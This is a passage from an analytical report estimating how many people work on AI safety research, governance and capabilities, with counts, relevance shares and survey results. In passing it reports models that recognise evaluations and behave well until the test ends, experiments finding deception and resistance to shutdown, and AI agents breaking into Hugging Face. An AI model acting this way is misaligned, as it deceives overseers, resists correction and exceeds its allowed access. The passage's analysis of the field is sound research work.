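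Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as operations, at these organisations. His interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is very uncertain.

80,000 Hours now gives a much higher total. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* estimates that there are "a few thousand people working on major AI risks", not all of whom focus on AI systems that seek power. It says the 2025 figure of 1,100 may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. That description is slightly too strict, since the lists also contain university groups and general technology institutes, but the CHAI researcher had made much the same complaint. Qureshi's *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026) repeats the estimate of a few thousand and defines the group as people focusing on the most important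 risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

Neither page divides these people between technical and governance work. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives a partial breakdown by risk, with about 1,000 people on AI alignment and control and only tens on many of the other risks from AI. Subtracting the 1,000 from "a few thousand" would not reliably give the number in governance, because the 1,000 may include policy researchers who work on loss of control, and the rest may include engineers who work on misuse. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because a handful of risks with tens of people each would not bring the total to a few thousand. These rough guesses are suitable for comparing AI risk with other world problems, but they don't show which of the two areas has more people.

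Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count in 2026. The closest substitute for the companies is a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, in which Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of their safety staff and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people at most. This is compatible with McAleese's count of 90 technical and 20 non-technical FTEs at the companies he lists, but his count could also be too low by a factor of two or more.

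Spending provides a weak check on the technical total. Fox's 2025 estimate of alignment spending was $276 million a year before he added a margin, or about $457,000 for each of the 604 FTEs. That is plausible for company researchers who need expensive computing power, but high for doctoral students and small non-profits. At an average of $250,000, the same money would pay for about 1,100 people, which is close to the 80,000 Hours figure for alignment and control. Fox's estimate covers only alignment, so it can't be used to check the ratio.

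### How to make or check a count

A better count would not require new mathematics, only consistent rules and more patience. It could go as follows:

1. Choose a date and define both areas before looking for people. Decide where evaluators, forecasters and grantmakers belong. If one of these decisions could change which area is larger, publish the total both ways.

2. Apply the same rules to trainees, support staff and part-time workers in both areas. Including the fellows of technical training programmes but not junior staff at think tanks, for example, would make governance look smaller than it is.

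3. Build each list from several kinds of source, such as directories, grant records, job boards and the author lists of recent papers. Search in Chinese as well as English, and go through the main AI companies one by one for both areas.

4. Estimate how much the lists miss by comparing two that different people made separately. Suppose that one has 70 organisations, the other has 50, and 35 appear on both. The second list then contains half of the first, which suggests that it contains about half of all the organisations there are, or 100 in total. The true number is probably higher, because well-known organisations tend to appear on every list. The method fails if one compiler copied from the other.

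5. Estimate people outside these organisations separately. For academics, take a random sample of authors of relevant papers and find out how much of their time goes to the subject. Do this for law and political science as well as computer science.

6. Ask each organisation for its number. Staff at CHAI and the Leverhulme Centre corrected their entries as soon as they saw them. Where nobody replies, record a low, a middle and a high estimate.

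7. Record total staff and the share of their work that targets catastrophic risk in separate columns. Someone with a narrower view of the risk can then change the second column without repeating the count.

8. Look for double counting. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety appear on both of McAleese's lists, so it is important to check that each person is on only one of them.

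9. To measure change, recount the earlier year under the new rules. Archived staff pages show how many people an organisation had at the time, which is better than assuming it was always its present size.

Someone who only wants to check an existing count can start with the largest organisations. In McAleese's lists, the ten largest account for about half of the FTEs in each area, so twenty enquiries would cover about half of the total. The remaining time is best spent looking for people on neither list.

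## Comparing alignment researchers with capabilities researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts slightly more people in technical safety research than in governance in 2025, so that count gives no reason to call alignment the more neglected of the two. People who call alignment more neglected usually compare it with capabilities research instead.

The best-known comparison is Aschenbrenner's ratio of about 300 capabilities researchers to every alignment researcher. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, published on his website, For Our Posterity, in March 2023, compares 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 people in machine learning. He guessed the second figure, starting from the 30,000 people who attended the ICML conference in 2021. It covers all of machine learning, so someone who trains software to read X-rays counts as a capabilities researcher. He found a smaller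 imbalance at OpenAI, which had about 7 people on its team for supervising superhuman systems and about 400 employees in all. He didn't blame the company, which he said wanted more alignment researchers but could find few good ones.

He also cited the field's small size in reply to people who think alignment is hopeless. All the effort put into alignment by then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so he considered the lack of a solution almost no evidence that the problem can't be solved.

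### Newer figures

Olson reported in Bloomberg in March 2026 that 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. That is at most 3.4%, or about 28 other employees for each person in safety. The Indian newspaper Mint reran the column as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

The companies would not give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai counted anyone whose work includes aligning AI with human values, keeping it secure, or preventing it from causing psychosis in users. It also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bug bounty participants are often outsiders,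 so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000. The search probably missed other people whose profiles give little detail about their work. Three of the companies said the estimates were too low, and Anthropic said its figure of 119 left out many people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI.

The 11,000 also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so there are fewer than 28 capabilities researchers for each person in safety. Because Glass.ai's definition of safety is much wider than alignment, the fall from 300 to 28 doesn't mean alignment has caught up.

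Publication counts cover universities as well as companies. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to find safety articles among English-language AI papers. ETO's *The state of global AI research* estimated that safety articles made up 2% of about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* again gave about 2%, or 45,000 articles, for 2018 to 2023.

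The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024, and its country tables imply that safety makes up about 3% of AI articles. ETO's *AI safety* reports 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, so the total is about 56,000. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles. Some of the increase from 2% may come from rounding or from the data revisions described in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Safety accounts for 4.5% of AI articles with American authors but only 1.5% of those with Chinese authors.

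The definition in ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* covers bias, explainability and robustness to noisy data as well as alignment, so alignment's own share is probably well below 3%.

Safety has a larger share at the leading machine-learning conferences, and that share has grown quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three of these conferences since 2019. It put fairness, explainability and factual errors in separate categories, and found that safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which also separates safety from ethics, found a similar rise, from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) used a wider definition and found that the share grew by only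 a third, from 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025.

| What is compared | Safety | Total | Others for each one in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | 300 | 100,000 | about 330 |
| OpenAI employees, 2023 (one alignment team) | 7 | 400 | 56 |
| Employees of four AI companies, 2026 | 373 | 11,000 | 28 |
| English-language AI articles, 2019 to 2024 | 56,000 | 1.85 million | 32 |
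| Conference papers, 2025, ethics separate | 1,282 | 20,000 | 15 |
| Conference papers, 2025, wide definition | over 2,000 | 18,000 | 7 |
| Conference papers, 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 12,000 | 11 |

Paper counts are a poor measure of how many people work on alignment and capabilities, especially at AI companies. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model sort the titles of several hundred publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was surprised to find safety's share falling at Anthropic. Readers replied that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. One also pointed out that these companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models, while many do publish commercially useful safety work. Published output therefore overstates safety's share of their research. Counts of conference papers, however, understate the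 work of alignment specialists, who often release it as preprints or blog posts.

Safety makes up a small minority in every row of the table, though its share of conference papers has risen a lot since Aschenbrenner wrote. Nobody knows how many people now work on capabilities for each alignment researcher.

### Capabilities researchers and marginal value

Even with perfect counts, comparing the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers would not show a newcomer how much good she could do in alignment. If returns are logarithmic and there are A alignment researchers, one more contributes k/A, where k is a constant. If A is 600, she contributes k/600 whether there are 20,000 capabilities researchers or 200,000.

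The obvious objection is that alignment has to keep up with capabilities, so progress should depend on the ratio of the two:

safety = k × ln(A / C) = k × ln A − k × ln C

Each doubling of C now makes the world less safe by 0.69k. This loss is the same whatever A is, so one more alignment researcher still adds k/A to safety. Removing one capabilities researcher adds k/C. With 600 people in alignment and 100,000 in capabilities, joining alignment does about 167 times as much good as leaving capabilities, so nearly all the effect of switching from capabilities to alignment comes from joining alignment.

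If safety depended on the ratio A/C instead of its logarithm, one more alignment researcher would add 1/C. Having more capabilities researchers would then make her less valuable, but the argument from the ratio works only if it makes her more valuable.

### Time, difficulty and recruits

These formulas hold everything else fixed, but a larger capabilities workforce may lead to dangerous systems sooner, make them harder to align, and give alignment teams more people to recruit.

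#### Less time

Suppose that alignment has had 3,000 person-years of work and has 600 researchers. If dangerous systems are ten years away, the total will reach 9,000 person-years, and a newcomer who works for the whole period adds k/900 (ten years at k/9,000 each). If more capabilities researchers cut the ten years to five, the total will reach only 6,000, and she adds k/1,200 (five years at k/6,000 each). Each year of her work is worth 50% more because less work gets done overall, but she has half as many years, so her total contribution falls by a quarter.

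If time is short, a donor who can pay for research this year should therefore care more about alignment, while a student who needs five years of training should care less, since she might finish too late to contribute. Neither can work out how much time is left from the number of researchers alone, because progress in capabilities also depends on computing power, and twice as many researchers would probably not halve the time.

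#### More work to do

New kinds of AI system can make old safety results obsolete, which affects the marginal value of alignment research. Suppose that alignment researchers will have done 6,000 person-years of work when dangerous systems arrive, and that a solution is equally likely to take 2,000 to 4,000, 4,000 to 8,000 or 8,000 to 16,000 person-years. Suppose also that, within each range, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work done. The chance of success is then 53%, and another 100 person-years would add 0.8 percentage points.

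Now suppose that capabilities research doubles the work required. The chance of success falls to 19%, but another 100 person-years still add 0.8 percentage points. If the work required quadruples, a solution takes at least 8,000 person-years, and an extra 100 add nothing. If the problem had been easy enough that 6,000 person-years were sure to solve it, extra work would have had no value, and making the problem harder would give it some. So a harder problem can raise, lower or not change the value of one more researcher.

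The ratio is more informative about routine testing. If companies release 40 models a year and each takes ten person-years to test properly, 200 testers can cover half of them. Another tester would cover an extra tenth of a model a year, whether there were 40 models or 80. If there were only 15, the existing testers could cover them all and another would have nothing to do. Comparing the number of testers with the output of capabilities research therefore shows whether there is a backlog, and until it is cleared, each additional tester may be nearly as useful as the last.

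#### People who could switch

Aschenbrenner found the size of machine learning hopeful, because he expected its researchers to move into alignment as awareness of the risk spread. If 1% of the 100,000 researchers in his figure switched, alignment would gain 1,000 people, more than McAleese's entire technical count for 2025. A lopsided ratio can therefore mean that the field could grow quickly, in which case many others would soon join anyone who enters now.

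Something like this may already be happening. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 from 2026. The search missed some links, including an estimated tenth of those to organisations, but far too few to explain the change. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated field. A person can publish one safety paper and go back to other work, though, so the 804 papers without a link don't represent 804 researchers who have moved into safety.

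### Governance faces the same workforce

Capabilities researchers create work for governance as well as alignment, so if alignment is neglected because they outnumber alignment researchers, the same test has to apply to governance. Using Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers and McAleese's counts for 2022, there were about 333 capabilities researchers for each person in technical safety and 1,000 for each person in governance, which makes governance three times as neglected as alignment by this measure.

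With the corrected 2025 counts and the same estimate of 100,000 capabilities researchers, the ratios are 166 and 200. Dividing 200 by 166 gives 1.2, which is the ratio of the two headcounts. The capabilities figure cancels out, so a better estimate of it would not help anyone choose between the areas.

Publication shares can't replace the missing governance figure. ETO's definition leaves out most public-policy research, and the conference project found only 26 papers on policy and governance among its 2,328 safety papers. People who draft bills or write for law journals have little reason to submit that work to a machine-learning conference.

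A fast-growing capabilities workforce could still be a reason to favour one area, because it may shorten the time left. Passing a law and setting up an agency may take longer than testing a new training method, which would count against governance if only a few years remain. But rules that slow development would give alignment researchers more time. In the example with 600 researchers and five years to go, a one-year delay would add 600 person-years of alignment work, as much as 120 more researchers would do in those five years. Whether anyone can win such a delay is a question about k for governance, which the ratio doesn't help answer.

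### Safety work that companies pay for

Calculating any such ratio also requires assigning each person to one side. Training models on human ratings is an alignment technique that also makes chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Every leading company already used it or a variant when Aschenbrenner wrote. If 1,000 of the 11,000 employees in Olson's tally do work like this, counting them as safety staff would lower the number of other employees per safety worker from 28 to 7. Her dispute with Anthropic is partly about whom to count, since the company says that safety is part of all its key teams.

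Companies have good reason to fund some alignment research as well as capabilities research. Suppose that a $5 million project to stop a chatbot from giving abusive answers would keep its maker from losing $8 million in business. The company will probably pay for it, and a donor who offers to pay instead mostly saves the company money. A $5 million study of whether future models might deceive their developers could be worth only $1 million to the company but far more to everyone else. A donor who funds that study pays for research that would not otherwise happen.

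*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a version of this problem with game theory. In its model, one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it doesn't get paid for all the benefits of its safety work. The analysis is about harms such as toxicity, misinformation and malicious use. The supplier would presumably have even less incentive to prevent a catastrophe that mostly hit people who had never been customers.

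Some critics think that commercial motives already dominate alignment research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes Dai's complaint that "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise". The conference papers give this some support. Alignment training, defences against adversarial inputs, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and safeguards help a company sell a product, and they account for 1,240 of the 2,328 papers. Scheming and deception account for 34, and control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, accounts for 9. But the largest topic, with 657 papers, is interpretability, which has much less obvious commercial value, and the smallest topics are among the newest.

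Company research still covers a fairly wide range of safety topics. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into nine approaches. They found no company papers on two newer approaches that academics and non-profits were exploring.

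A survey of machine-learning experts offers weak evidence that the gap is widest for catastrophic risks. 70% said safety research should have more priority. When the question mentioned biased AI as an example of a safety problem, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are particularly neglected. The difference may just mean that the respondents worry less about bias. The survey also didn't measure what companies spend.

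Companies can also abandon work that isn't profitable. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superhuman systems, but the team was gone within a year, according to Mint's version of the column. Even so, AI companies profit from some alignment work, and they have much less reason to pay for work on rules that would restrict them. Other things being equal, company money should make alignment less neglected than governance, at least for the parts of alignment that improve a product.

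## Discounting technical work that does not target catastrophe

McAleese's corrected 2025 count of 604 FTEs in technical safety research includes both work that would help prevent a catastrophe and work that only makes current chatbots more pleasant or reliable. Comparing technical research with catastrophic-risk governance therefore requires estimating how much of that total remains after removing work with other aims.

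### What each kind of work would contribute

McAleese assigned each organisation to one category. Among the active organisations, 122 FTEs are in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 82 in language-model safety, 21 in security and 8 in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and agency. The largest category is "miscellaneous", with 190. How much these people's work would help prevent a catastrophe depends on whether it would still be useful for systems far more capable than today's, including systems that can deceive the people who check them.

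Much language-model safety research adjusts a model until its outputs look right. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual map of the field, lists the assumptions behind this approach. The approach assumes, among other things, that progress is fairly smooth, that models find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt, and that alignment is easier than the capabilities that would make a model dangerous. If these assumptions are wrong, the same training could produce a model that only appears aligned.

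Interpretability would help a great deal if it let researchers read a model's aims from its internal activity, because they would no longer have to trust its answers. But a method that explains only parts of a model could miss those aims.

Evaluations can warn people that a system has become dangerous but don't make it safe, so their value depends on what companies and governments do with the results. They also become harder to trust as models improve, since a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Arb Research lists a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues whose title reports that language models often know when someone is evaluating them.

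Security work can keep thieves from stealing a powerful model and might stop a model from copying itself to outside computers. Both protections become more important as models improve. Security work also includes products that protect today's chatbots from malicious prompts, but these products would matter less in a catastrophe.

Agent foundations is mostly about very capable systems. Its researchers ask, for example, whether a system that can rewrite itself could be made to keep its original goals. A good answer would be extremely useful but is hard to test on current models. AI control, which tries to use even misaligned models safely, has 11 FTEs. Its methods are meant for the first transformative systems and might fail with much more capable ones.

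### Assigning relevance shares

A relevance share is the fraction of a group's work that targets catastrophic risk. The calculation has four steps:

1. Define the failure to be prevented.
2. For each category, estimate how much of the work would make that failure less likely if the researchers achieved what they set out to do.
3. Multiply each category's FTEs by its share and add up the results. The sum is the adjusted headcount.
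4. Repeat the calculation with shares that a reasonable critic would choose, and report both totals.

Step 2 assumes the work succeeds because doubts about success belong in k, the constant for how much progress extra work brings. Someone who expects agent foundations to fail should give it a low k. Lowering its relevance share as well would count the same doubt twice.

The shares in the following table are illustrative and not based on data. The strict set counts only work to prevent loss of control of systems far more capable than today's, and assumes that most methods developed on current models won't carry over to those systems. The generous set also counts work to prevent catastrophic misuse, and assumes that most methods will carry over.

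| Category | FTEs | Strict share | Strict total | Generous share | Generous total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 190 | 20% | 38 | 70% | 133 |
| Interpretability | 122 | 40% | 49 | 90% | 110 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 40% | 40 | 100% | 100 |
| Language-model safety | 82 | 10% | 8 | 60% | 49 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | 30% | 9 | 70% | 20 |
| Security | 21 | 20% | 4 | 60% | 13 |
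| Agent foundations and other theory | 17 | 90% | 15 | 100% | 17 |
| Control and monitoring of models' reasoning | 15 | 80% | 12 | 100% | 15 |
| Everything else | 28 | 20% | 6 | 60% | 17 |
| Total | 604 | 30% | 181 | 78% | 474 |

The adjusted headcount is therefore between about 180 and 475. The two totals follow from different views of the problem, so the range isn't a confidence interval. Someone who finds both views equally plausible could use the average, about 330. These figures aren't comparable with McAleese's 500 non-technical FTEs until those are discounted too.

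The miscellaneous category accounts for about a third of the difference between the totals, so better information about it would be the most useful. It includes 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind, 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and 78 at four organisations that mainly train or host researchers. Changing the share for theory hardly affects the result because so few people work on theory.

The labels are also crude. McAleese put all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, but Arb Research lists separate teams there for control, alignment evaluations and several other subjects. A more careful estimate would assign a share to each team.

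A low adjusted headcount makes technical research more attractive only to someone whose work would be more relevant than average. Under the strict shares, a newcomer whose work is entirely relevant adds k/181 instead of k/604, about 3.3 times as much. If only 30% of her work is relevant, the discount makes no difference to her, because she adds 0.3 × k/181, or about k/604.

It is less clear how much to count researchers who have no interest in catastrophe but whose results might help prevent one. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an older post, argues for giving them substantial credit. One commenter gave the post about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but thought a larger discount was more likely. He expected alignment to need focused attention, and doubted that people pursuing other goals would help much with some of its core problems. If he is right, adding the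 academics missing from McAleese's list would raise the raw count much more than the adjusted one.

### How the work is distributed

Arb Research sorted a year of public work, up to November 2025, into about 70 research agendas and estimated the staff on most of them. The largest is iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting models based on their outputs, with more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". That is nearly as many as McAleese counted in the whole field. The totals are close because McAleese counted only full-time safety teams, while Arb Research included the teams that do iterative alignment at most AI companies. Red-teaming, capability evaluations and safeguards that block harmful outputs each have at least 100 FTEs.

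Far fewer people work on theory. Arb Research's estimates for eight theory agendas total 14 to 73 FTEs, excluding agent foundations, for which it gives no figure. So there are probably at least seven times as many people adjusting current models as working on these eight agendas.

Some researchers do work on the hard problems. For some agendas, Arb Research also recorded how bad a situation the work is meant to handle. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive their developers without practice. Thirteen agendas with staff estimates target this case, and those estimates total 229 to 675 FTEs. The true number is lower than the sum suggests, because one person can appear under several agendas. Still, reverse-engineering models accounts for 100 to 200 FTEs, and tests for deception and situational awareness account for another 60 to 150. To conclude that almost nobody works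 on the hard problems, someone would have to think that this work doesn't really address them.

These estimates are rough. Arb Research's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the subjects. A reader from AE Studio, one of the groups covered, found that the first version listed the group's papers under made-up titles, apparently generated by a language model. The entry now has the correct titles.

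Conference papers give a similar picture of where most effort goes, but they undercount some of the most relevant work. For example, only 9 of the conference safety papers counted earlier were about control, whereas Arb Research found 22 papers and posts on it in one year. Using conference papers to set relevance shares would therefore understate how much of the field's work targets catastrophe.

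### The 2025 expert survey

Expert opinion on which research reduces severe harm is another source of evidence. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 topics in AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people did so.

The respondents rated each topic from 1 to 5 in two ways. Importance was their agreement that solving the topic's main challenges, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Tractability was their agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the 76 topics that had enough ratings. These are the top and bottom five:

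| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
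| 5 | Evaluating hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 72 | Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 |
| 73 | Protecting models from extraction through queries | 3.00 | 2.67 | 8.00 |
| 74 | Why very large networks generalise well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | How training moves through possible networks | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

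Evaluation and monitoring ranked high, and the general theory of deep learning ranked low. Only the importance scores are useful for relevance shares, because tractability belongs in k. Importance and tractability can differ a lot. Controlling access to models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and came 44th. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its answers are false, scored 4.25 for importance and came 39th.

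The importance scores also don't translate directly into shares. An average of 4 out of 5 means that respondents tended to agree with a statement, not that 80% of the work is relevant. At most, the scores can help rank the categories by share. They support a high share for evaluations but are less helpful for theory, since embedded agency, one of the main subjects in agent foundations, scored a middling 3.55.

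A more serious limitation for this purpose is that the survey defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, far below the catastrophes considered here. Research that prevents an accident on that scale might do nothing to stop a system from escaping human control. The two-year, $10 million test also puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

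The sample is small too. Only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 2, the topic would have dropped to a tie for 14th place. Respondents chose which topics to rate, often their own specialities, and most were in machine learning or computer science. All the topics in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability had too few ratings to be ranked. The survey also didn't count how many people already work on each topic, so a high score doesn't show that a topic is neglected.

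Respondents disagreed most about designing AI systems whose safety can be verified mathematically. Twelve people rated this topic, and their scores typically differed from the average by more than 1.5 points on the five-point scale. Analysing the circuits inside neural networks was the next most divisive topic. Both are attempts to solve hard problems directly, and researchers also disagree about whether the field should make more attempts of this kind.

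### The dispute over easy and hard problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that the field mostly avoids the hard problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he wrote that its most successful strategy is to choose easy problems over "plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. He thinks people flinch from a hard problem and then find a reason why their own project isn't streetlighting.

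Wentworth started from the claim and didn't try to persuade sceptics, who he expected to include most of the field. One reader replied that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince other researchers that their projects were doomed, and doubted that he could. Another agreed that most work on current models was streetlighting (choosing problems because they are easy to work on) but thought it unreasonable to dismiss the whole field for falling short of an ideal.

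Well-meaning researchers could understandably end up where Wentworth says they are. If AI could cause a catastrophe, alignment seems like the most important problem, but researchers can only experiment on systems that exist, so they start by aligning those. Soon a non-profit may be doing the same testing and monitoring as a company's own safety team.

Other researchers, including Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), think that work on present models makes the hard problems manageable. Arb Research summarises their approach as saying that researchers should use simple tools on concrete safety problems and measure whether they work, rather than wait for a complete account of how a model operates. The same DeepMind team had already reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into understandable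 parts, performed poorly on practical tasks, and had made them a lower priority. Without such tests, researchers might have taken much longer to notice the poor performance.

Experiments have also uncovered failures that matter to the theorists. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misaligned much more broadly. Later experiments found deception and resistance to shutdown in models not trained for either. Goals that generalise in unintended ways are a classic hard problem, and researchers can now study a version of it in existing models.

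This is good evidence that some hard problems show up early, but weaker evidence about problems that might appear only once a system can fool its supervisors. Researchers can study small models trained to deceive, and the 14 survey respondents who rated such work gave it 4.07 for importance. But researchers can't be sure that these models resemble one that learned to deceive by itself. Whether to use something like the strict or the generous shares therefore depends largely on how similar future failures will be to present ones. Someone who shares Wentworth's view might count less work than the strict set does. Counting only theory would leave 17 of the 604 FTEs.

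The two sides also have trouble agreeing on what progress looks like. In a 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith considers whether the difficulty of evaluating alignment research could be a barrier to automating it with AI. Humans face the same difficulty. Other people can repeat an experiment, but it may take years to find out whether a theory of agency is useful. Funders who want visible results will therefore tend to favour experiments, even if theory is more important.

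### Differences in researchers' productivity

A relevance share reflects what a person works on but doesn't measure how much she gets done. If a few senior people produce most of the progress, the number of researchers can be a poor measure of how much research is happening.

Suppose one area has 600 people and another has 300. In the first, 30 people each produce ten times as much as an ordinary researcher, and in the second, 45 do. If an ordinary researcher produces one unit, the first area produces 300 + 570 = 870 units and the second produces 450 + 255 = 705. The first area has twice as many people but only about 1.2 times as much output.

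Nobody seems to have measured how unequal productivity is in AI safety. The closest evidence in the expert survey is that, of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. The question was open-ended, so others may have agreed without mentioning it. Even so, these answers are better evidence that excellent researchers are scarce than of how much more they produce.

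Skill matters most in the smallest agendas, which can depend on a single person. Arb Research estimates that three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. If its leader left, headcount would fall by only a third, but the work might stop. Agent foundations has already lost its largest group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical team of 10, which McAleese lists as closed in 2024. The remaining groups have 8 full-time equivalents between them.

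Measuring output would be hard, because people's views on the dispute affect whom they consider productive. Someone who agrees with Wentworth may think that a widely cited expert on chatbot safety has contributed almost nothing. It would be more practical to count project leaders separately from trainees and junior staff, in both technical work and governance. Leaders are also the people who can supervise newcomers.

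For someone choosing a career, her own productivity in each area could matter more than how much work others already do there. If she would do w times as much as an ordinary researcher, her marginal value is about w × k/R, where R is the work already in the area, measured in the same units. Suppose k is the same in both areas and R is a fifth as large in governance as in technical research. She would still do twice as much good in technical research if she were ten times as productive there as in governance.

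## Deciding which AI policy work counts

McAleese's count of people in governance should be reduced in much the same way as his count of technical researchers. The first version of his non-technical list has 489 FTEs, but some of the people counted study subjects such as bias in hiring software or China's military purchasing. Many more people work on AI policy outside the list, most of them for ethics and rights organisations, company compliance teams or national-security agencies. Few of them took their jobs to prevent a catastrophe, though some of their work could help to do so.

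### A test for borderline bodies

A simple way to judge a borderline organization is to ask whether its work would change if everyone learned that AI could never cause mass death or escape human control. The Secure AI Project, an American group that promotes state laws on AI safety, would have little left to do, while a team that checks hiring software for racial bias would carry on as before.

Many organizations work on both catastrophic AI risk and other AI policy issues. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* describes how Encode AI, a youth-led campaign group, helped pass SB 53, the California law that succeeded the vetoed SB 1047. Encode also helped pass the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images posted without the subject's consent. If AI posed no catastrophic risk, Encode would probably have done much less for SB 53 but just as much for the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

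The test works better on projects than on mission statements, which are usually too vague. Suppose an institute has 20 staff. Ten study bias in hiring and would change nothing. Five draft rules for reporting catastrophic incidents and would stop. The other five want inspectors to have the power to audit AI companies. They would continue but drop the part about dangerous capabilities, which is a fifth of their work, equivalent to one person's. The relevance share is then (5 + 1) / 20, or 30%.

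This 30% is based on what the staff are aiming at, but their work can reduce catastrophic risk even when that isn't their aim. An inspector might use the new audit powers to discover that a company had hidden a dangerous test result, even if the people who drafted those powers were mostly thinking about bias. Technical research got credit for any result that would make a catastrophe less likely, whatever the researcher's motive, and the same standard should apply to policy work. Counting half of the remaining audit work adds 2 FTEs and raises the share to 40%. It makes sense to report 30% as the low estimate and 40% as the high one.

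The test can mislead when applied to people who carry out a law. The work of a compliance officer who files incident reports under SB 53 should count, because California would probably not have passed the law in that form if nobody had been worried about catastrophe. The test could miss her work because she may never think about catastrophe herself, and would keep filing the reports for as long as the law required it.

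The test can also be hard to apply to people who don't state their reasons. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, describes a joint submission by about ten civil-society organisations to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI, but the submission named no specific risk because they worried that officials who disagreed would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. The joint submission passes the test, since these groups might not have written it without their private concern about catastrophe, but anyone judging it by its wording would have excluded it.

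### Ethics and rights

Ethics and rights organisations campaign on discrimination, privacy, surveillance and harm to children. They often ask for incident reporting, outside audits and regulators who can demand documents, all of which could also help reduce catastrophic risks.

State attorneys general are an example of this. Most of their AI work is consumer protection, but *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of them told OpenAI to preserve its records after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Earlier, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated OpenAI's plan to change from a non-profit to a for-profit company and imposed safeguards. AI safety groups briefed both offices, which already had the power to do this.

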